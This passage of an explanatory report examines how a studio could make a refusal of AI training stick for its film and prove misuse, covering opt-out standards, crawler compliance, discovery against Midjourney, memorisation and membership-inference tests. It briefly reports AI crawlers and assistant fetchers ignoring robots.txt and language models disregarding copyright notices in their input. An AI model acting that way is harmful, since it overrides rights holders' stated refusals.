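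The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, set up a working group on AI preferences in 2025. Traditional robots.txt instructions control whether a crawler may fetch a page, but not what the crawler's owner may do with the page afterwards. The group has been drafting a common vocabulary for preferences about that later use, so that a site could allow search engines but refuse AI training. The site would state its preference in robots.txt or in the information that a web server sends with a file.

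A community group at the web standards body W3C designed the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) around the European opt-out. A website sets a value of 1 to reserve its data mining rights and can add a link to its licensing terms. The value can go in a file on the site, in the server's response or in a page's code. The protocol also covers e-books and PDFs, which makes it more useful to publishers than to film studios.

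Really Simple Licensing, launched in September 2025, is for owners who may want to sell permission. It lets them publish terms that software can read, including a price or a ban on training. Websites usually link to the terms from robots.txt, but owners can also embed them in some types of files.

Content Credentials are signed records of where a picture or video came from, and they travel with the file. An owner can include a "training and data mining" assertion that separately allows or forbids data mining, AI training and the training of generative AI. The signature depends on the exact contents of the file, so it no longer matches if someone recompresses the video. An owner can also add an invisible watermark so that the record can still be found in a database.

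| Form of refusal | What it attaches to | Survives copying to another site | Survives re-encoding | Survives cutting into clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | A website or part of one | No | No | No |
| IETF AI preferences | A website or a server's response | No | No | No |
| TDMRep | A website, page or response, or an e-book or PDF | No, for a video | No | No |
| Really Simple Licensing | Usually a website, sometimes a file | Only if embedded in the file | Usually not | Usually not |
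| Content Credentials | A file | Yes, unless the site strips metadata | Only through a watermark or similar link | Possibly, through a watermark |
| Universal's notice | The picture in the end credits | Yes, if the copy is complete | Yes | No |

Re-encoding is a normal part of preparing data. Ge and colleagues convert their videos to a common format, H.264, as does *Open-Sora 2.0*, while *VidaForge* uses H.265. Embedded metadata would therefore often disappear even if the collector had received it. The notice in the credits stays on the screen after re-encoding, but it is lost when the software separates the credits from the scenes.

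An invisible watermark throughout the film, linked to a refusal in a public database, would last longest. But developers would have to check for it, and in the technical reports on video models, watermarks appear mainly as visible marks to crop out. In the meantime, Universal could add ordinary metadata to its trailers at little cost, which would at least reach developers that check files before processing them.

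### Whether crawlers obey

In the 2025 study *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim and colleagues at Duke University tested whether bots comply with robots.txt. They used the university's web logs to follow 130 bots that identified themselves, along with many anonymous ones, for 40 days, and changed the instructions in the file to see how the same bots responded to different rules. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. The study covered one institution's websites, so the rates might differ for a film studio.

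*Somesite I Used To Crawl*, first published in 2024 by Liu and colleagues, was more favourable to the big developers. It found that most AI crawlers run by large companies respected robots.txt, but most crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants did not. Assistants usually fetch a page to answer a user's question rather than to collect training data.

TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI bots, estimated that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and its figures combine different kinds of bot. Even so, all three sources suggest that a refusal in robots.txt will stop only some collectors.

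These measurements probably overstate how effective robots.txt is for films. They cover crawlers that visit web pages, but people often collect videos with download programs that request a file much as a viewer's browser would and never check robots.txt.

### Whether AI models heed a notice they can read

Other experiments test whether trained AI models respect a copyright notice in their input. In *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* (2024), Xu and colleagues built 43,200 simulated user requests, varying the wording, and gave language models copyrighted material with various forms of notice. Many popular models ignored the notices. In one example, a model refused when a user asked for protected text directly, but complied when the text was already in its input, even with a notice attached.

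*Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025) later extended the test to models that can also interpret images. It used 50,000 pairs of requests and copyrighted content, some with a notice and some without. Even leading commercial models often failed to respect the copyright when the notice was present. This test is closer to the case of a film, since a model may have to read the notice from an image.

Some of these failures are debatable. A person may be entitled to translate a page for private study or quote from it in a review, and a model that refused every such request would give the notice more force than the law does. Newer models may also behave differently from those tested.

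More importantly for Universal, the experiments test how a finished model responds to requests, not how it is trained. A finished model can refuse a request, but a model in training can't reject the clips that people and filtering software have chosen for it. A chatbot that scored perfectly in these experiments might refuse to copy out the screenplay of *The Odyssey* for a user even if its developer had trained it on the film.

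The results would be more relevant if a developer used such a model to check files before training. *LynnReal-Omni* and *Motif-Video 2B* already use AI models to inspect clips for quality, and those models could also look for text that forbids training. The model would only have to recognise and report a refusal, which is easier than deciding whether to obey one. But the check would have to happen before the software discards the credits, and the developer would have to apply the answer to the whole film.

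## Whether a studio can prove that its film was used

Universal can do little about a developer that ignores the notice in *The Odyssey* unless it can show that the developer trained on the film. So far, no public evidence shows that any developer has. The best proof would be the developer's own training data, which a studio can normally get only by suing. Public datasets, outputs that resemble the film and statistical tests can help to justify a lawsuit, but they don't rule out innocent explanations.

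### What Midjourney has to hand over

Midjourney must give Universal, Disney and Warner Bros. its training data under an order that Magistrate Judge Richlin approved on 29 September 2026. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), Midjourney must identify every place where it stores the image and video datasets for its image models v4 to v8 and its video model. It must then copy all the data to cloud storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control. The copy must include captions, metadata and any embedding vectors (lists of numbers that help software find similar pictures) that Midjourney has kept.

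A named person must also declare under penalty of perjury that Midjourney left nothing out, and the studios can question that person under oath. Without this declaration, a studio that did not find its film could not tell whether Midjourney had never used it or had left something out.

The studios have to do the searching because Midjourney chose in November 2025 to answer their written questions by handing over its records, which a federal rule sometimes allows. Their experts could convert frames from *Shrek* into embedding vectors and look for close matches among billions of pictures. The two sides share the costs of transfer and storage.

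The search will probably reveal nothing about the finished *Odyssey*. The film opened in July 2026, after Midjourney had launched the first test version of V8 on 17 March and V8.1 on 14 April, according to *Midjourney V8 Prompting* (2026). Midjourney could have trained those versions on early trailers, posters and stills, but it would have needed an unreleased copy to train them on the film itself. Some of the V8 data may be newer, since Midjourney's *V8.1 is now the default model* says the company was still training an improved version of one feature.

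Universal may learn more about its notice from older films. *How to Train Your Dragon* and *The Bad Guys 2* both came out with the notice in summer 2025, months before V8. If the experts found one of those films complete with its credits, Universal could show that Midjourney had a copy containing the notice. But if they found only shots from the trailers, Midjourney could say that it never received the notice.

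Even a complete copy of the data may not show what Midjourney did with each file. A group of artists is suing Midjourney and other companies in a separate case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*. By 13 January 2026, Midjourney had reported handing over substantially all the relevant training data, partly on hard drives, according to *Andersen v Stability AI Joint Case Man Statement* (2026). In *Discovery Dispute Midjourney filtering of data* (2025), a month earlier, the artists complained that Midjourney would describe the filters it "typically applies" to its data only in general terms. A picture on the company's drives might have failed those filters. Universal could still sue over the copy on the drive, but would find it harder to prove that the copy contributed to a model.

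Courts do not always give plaintiffs their own copy of the datasets. In *Bartz*, the plaintiffs had to inspect them at Anthropic, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Disney sues Midjourney Sarah Andersen seeks all datasets used by Midjourney* (2025). Searching for film frames takes a lot of computing, so the Midjourney arrangement is much more useful to a studio.

A studio also needs enough evidence to start a case. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) notes that the studios based their suits against Midjourney and MiniMax on the recognisable characters that the systems produce. They would have less evidence to cite in a complaint against a developer that blocks those characters.

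### What journalists have found in public datasets

Some developers train on datasets that anyone can download and search. In November 2024 The Atlantic reported that AI companies had trained on dialogue from more than 138,000 films and television episodes. The dialogue came from OpenSubtitles, a collection of subtitle files from discs and streaming services. Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025) lists Apple, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Bloomberg and Anthropic among the companies that used OpenSubtitles for language models.

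The finding was good evidence that developers had used Hollywood's writing without permission. Bloomberg had documented its use of the subtitles in a paper about its model. But the files contained no pictures or sound, so a video generator could not have learned from them what a film looked like. They would not normally contain an end-credits notice either, because subtitles mainly transcribe speech. A studio could still object to the copying, since American law generally treats subtitles as derivative works, which need the film owner's permission.

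In September 2025, Alex Reisner, who had written the Atlantic article, reported that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Runway, ByteDance, Snap and Tencent had downloaded millions of YouTube videos to train video generators. Nieman Lab (2025) put the total at at least 15 million and noted that some of the use was for research. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia replied that they respected creators and believed their use was legal, according to No Film School's *Big Tech Scraped Nearly 16 Million YouTube Videos to Train AI*.

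Runway seems to have looked specifically for film scenes. No Film School describes a spreadsheet, leaked to 404 Media by a former Runway employee, that contained praise for the "high quality scenes from movies" on certain YouTube channels. The spreadsheet would help a studio show what Runway wanted, but the studio would still have to find its own scenes on those channels.

The Atlantic published a tool for searching the video datasets. beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025) reproduces The Atlantic's warning that companies may have left out some of the videos when they trained their models. A match therefore shows that a video was available to a developer in a convenient form, which makes it more likely that the developer trained on it but doesn't prove it.

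None of these datasets can contain the finished *Odyssey*, because journalists examined them before the film came out. Reisner's selected articles up to July 2026 cover books, songs, film dialogue and online video, but not a dataset of complete feature films. The closest to a public account of such a dataset is Skywork AI's report that it had collected more than 280,000 films, but a studio cannot tell from that total which films were included.

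### When a model's output resembles a film

If a video generator reproduced a shot from *The Odyssey* almost exactly, Universal would have strong evidence that the developer had trained on that shot. Researchers call this kind of copying memorisation. In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often it happens. They took captions from the 500 most duplicated videos in WebVid-10M, a large public dataset, because earlier research had found that models tend to memorise repeated examples. They gave the captions to models trained on that dataset and compared every frame of each generated video with every frame of the training videos.

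A result counted as memorised if even one frame scored above 0.4 on a similarity scale where identical pictures score 1. By that measure, 3.8% to 20.2% of the results were memorised, depending on the model. The researchers had chosen the captions most likely to cause copying, so ordinary requests should produce far fewer copies.

*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more reassuring result for developers. The researchers tested seven video models on 1,000 captions from WebVid-10M and found average similarity scores of about 0.24, compared with about 0.7 in similar tests of image generators. They concluded that the video models were not reproducing their training data pixel by pixel. However, the developers of some commercial models have not disclosed their training data, so a low score could mean that a model had never seen the clips.

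An average can also hide occasional copies, and one clear copy would be more useful to a studio than a high average. Both studies tested the model VideoCrafter2. It averaged 0.25 in Potter and colleagues' test and 0.27 in Chen and colleagues', but about 4% of its results in the second test still counted as memorised. Potter and colleagues also noticed that its videos sometimes contained watermarks from copyrighted training videos.

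A developer may have trained a model on a film even if the model never produces copies of it. *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) tracked the output of a video model, CogVideoX-2b, as it was trained further on a single clip. At first its videos had nothing to do with the clip. Later they all showed the same kind of scene and movement, such as a breaking wave, but the details varied between attempts. By the end, every attempt produced the clip itself. If a developer stopped training at the middle stage, the model's output would look like an ordinary wave even though the clip had been used.

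When a copy does appear, Universal has to show that it didn't come from the trailers, posters or stills that the sceptical lawyers mentioned. Fans and news sites repost the shots in a trailer most, so a model is more likely to memorise them than a shot from the middle of the film. A video model can also copy still pictures. Chen and colleagues found that one such model copied pictures from the dataset used to train the image generator it was built on.

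A user may also have supplied the likeness. Many video generators can animate a picture, so a user who uploads a publicity still can get a video of Odysseus that is not evidence the generator was trained on the film. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (Chowdhury and Tonmoy, 2026) describes a detector for this kind of copying. The detector caught 138 of 139 test videos that the researchers had made from pictures of protected characters, and wrongly flagged none of 112 others.

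That result is weaker than it looks because Chowdhury and Tonmoy made the two sets of videos with different generators, so the detector may have learned partly to tell the generators apart. They describe its output as a signal for people to review, not a finding of infringement, and the detector does not try to detect memorisation.

Universal's strongest evidence would be a close copy of a shot that never appeared in its publicity, generated from a text prompt with no image attached. Several such copies, of shots from different parts of *The Odyssey*, would make it unlikely that the model had learned them from a trailer. They still might not show that the developer's copy of the film included the credits, since fans could have posted those scenes separately.

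### Statistical tests for training data

Even when a model has not memorised a training video, it may handle that video slightly differently from one it was not trained on. Membership inference tests look for this difference. In *VidLeaks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed such a test for video. Their software writes a caption for the video and asks the model to generate videos from that caption. It then checks how closely the results match the original's most distinctive frames, and how consistent the results are with one another. Close matches and consistent results both suggest that the video was in the training data.

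They tried this on three models whose training data is public. The table shows what share of the training videos the test found when it was set to accuse 1% of unused videos wrongly:

| What the tester has | AnimateDiff | Mira | InstructVideo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known examples of used and unused videos | 49.6% | 12.0% | 45.0% |
| Known examples of unused videos only | 27.7% | 9.0% | 59.3% |
| Only the video in question | 12.6% | 5.1% | 62.3% |

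The last row would usually apply to a studio that suspects a commercial developer, or perhaps the second row if the studio had videos made after the developer finished training. The test misses most training videos for two of the three models, so a negative result would be weak evidence that a film wasn't used.

The likelihood ratio is the rate of correct accusations divided by the rate of wrong ones. It measures how strongly a positive result supports the accusation. In the last row, the ratio is 12.6 for AnimateDiff, 5.1 for Mira and 62.3 for InstructVideo. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) cites a ratio above 10 as a common threshold for strong forensic evidence.

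If other evidence gave a one in ten chance that a developer had used *The Odyssey*, a positive result would raise that to about 36% at Mira's ratio, 58% at AnimateDiff's and 87% at InstructVideo's. A plaintiff in an American civil case generally has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, so a positive result for AnimateDiff or InstructVideo could in theory be enough.

This calculation assumes that the 1% error rate would hold for the film in question, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Wang and colleagues took their used and unused videos from different datasets, so their test may have partly detected differences in style or subject rather than whether the model had trained on a video. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo 2, warns about this problem. In its controlled experiment, one of the tests identified only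 48 of 1,982 scientific papers.

Near-copies cause even larger errors. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on news articles but left out slightly different versions of the same articles. A test calibrated to wrongly flag 1% of unused articles as training data flagged 99.7% of the left-out versions. Removing the closest duplicates before training did not solve the problem.

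Trailers, fan clips and recompressed copies could cause the same problem in testing whether a model was trained on *The Odyssey*, although Liu and colleagues studied text and small images, not video. Their tests were good at detecting that a model had trained on some version of an article. That might be enough for a studio, which usually owns the trailer as well as the film. But Universal could not use such a result to show that a developer had received the version with the notice.

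Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. To measure how often a test gives false positives, a studio would need to run it on versions of the developer's model that had not trained on the film. The studio doesn't have those versions, and retraining a large model to create them would be impractically expensive. American judges consider a method's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, so they could exclude the test on these grounds.

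A developer could also try to defeat the test. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) considers an accused company that paraphrases texts before training on them. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning but makes current tests unreliable, because they rely heavily on exact wording. A developer might similarly crop, recolour or otherwise alter a film's frames, though the paper deals only with text.

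**Testing a whole film.** A studio could get a more reliable answer by testing many clips together. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) explains the method. The tester scores a suspect collection, P, and a comparable collection, U, that the developer certainly did not use. The starting assumption is that the suspect collection does not score higher on average:

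mean score of P ≤ mean score of U

The tester rejects that assumption only if a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A single feature film contains enough shots to form a collection. It is harder to find comparable material that nobody outside the studio has seen, but Universal may have unused takes from the same production, with the same actors, costumes and cameras. The developer would argue that these takes differ from the ones in the film because a director discards takes for a reason.

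Zhang and colleagues recommend three sounder kinds of proof. One is to extract a copy of the work from the model. The other two are to add special material or hidden marks to the work before its release and then test whether the model responds to them. Because the owner chooses the marks at random, it can compare the model's response to them with its response to marks the owner might have chosen instead, and calculate the odds of a coincidence.

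*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* reports that, at an injection rate of 10%, hidden marks in text allowed correct detection 73.4% of the time with 1% false accusations. A single film would be a tiny part of a large video dataset, so its marks might be much harder to detect. Universal could still try marking the disc and streaming versions of its next film, but it would be too late for any copy of *The Odyssey* already circulating without marks, including the one somebody posted on X.

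### What developers have to publish

A studio would have less to investigate if developers had to disclose what they trained on. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training content, and the European Commission published a template for it in July 2025. Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets.

Under the template, developers name the large public datasets they used and describe other sources more generally. For material they collected from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, or fewer if the developer is a small company. They do not have to list individual works. If a developer had saved the leaked copy of *The Odyssey* from X, its summary might list X's domain, but so might the summary of a developer that had collected only ordinary posts.

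The summary also gives the date when the developer last acquired training data. If that date is before July 2026, the developer almost certainly did not train on the finished film. A later date shows only that the developer could have trained on it.

A similar California law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including where the data came from, when they collected it, whether they bought or licensed any of it, and whether it includes copyrighted material. A developer can disclose that it used copyrighted material without naming any films. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

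The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Senate, would give studios something closer to what they are getting from Midjourney. A copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on its works could subpoena records identifying those works. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume it had copied them unless it proved otherwise. Universal could then seek a developer's records on *The Odyssey* without first finding a suspicious video or filing an infringement suit. Like the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the TRAIN Act will lapse unless this Congress passes it.
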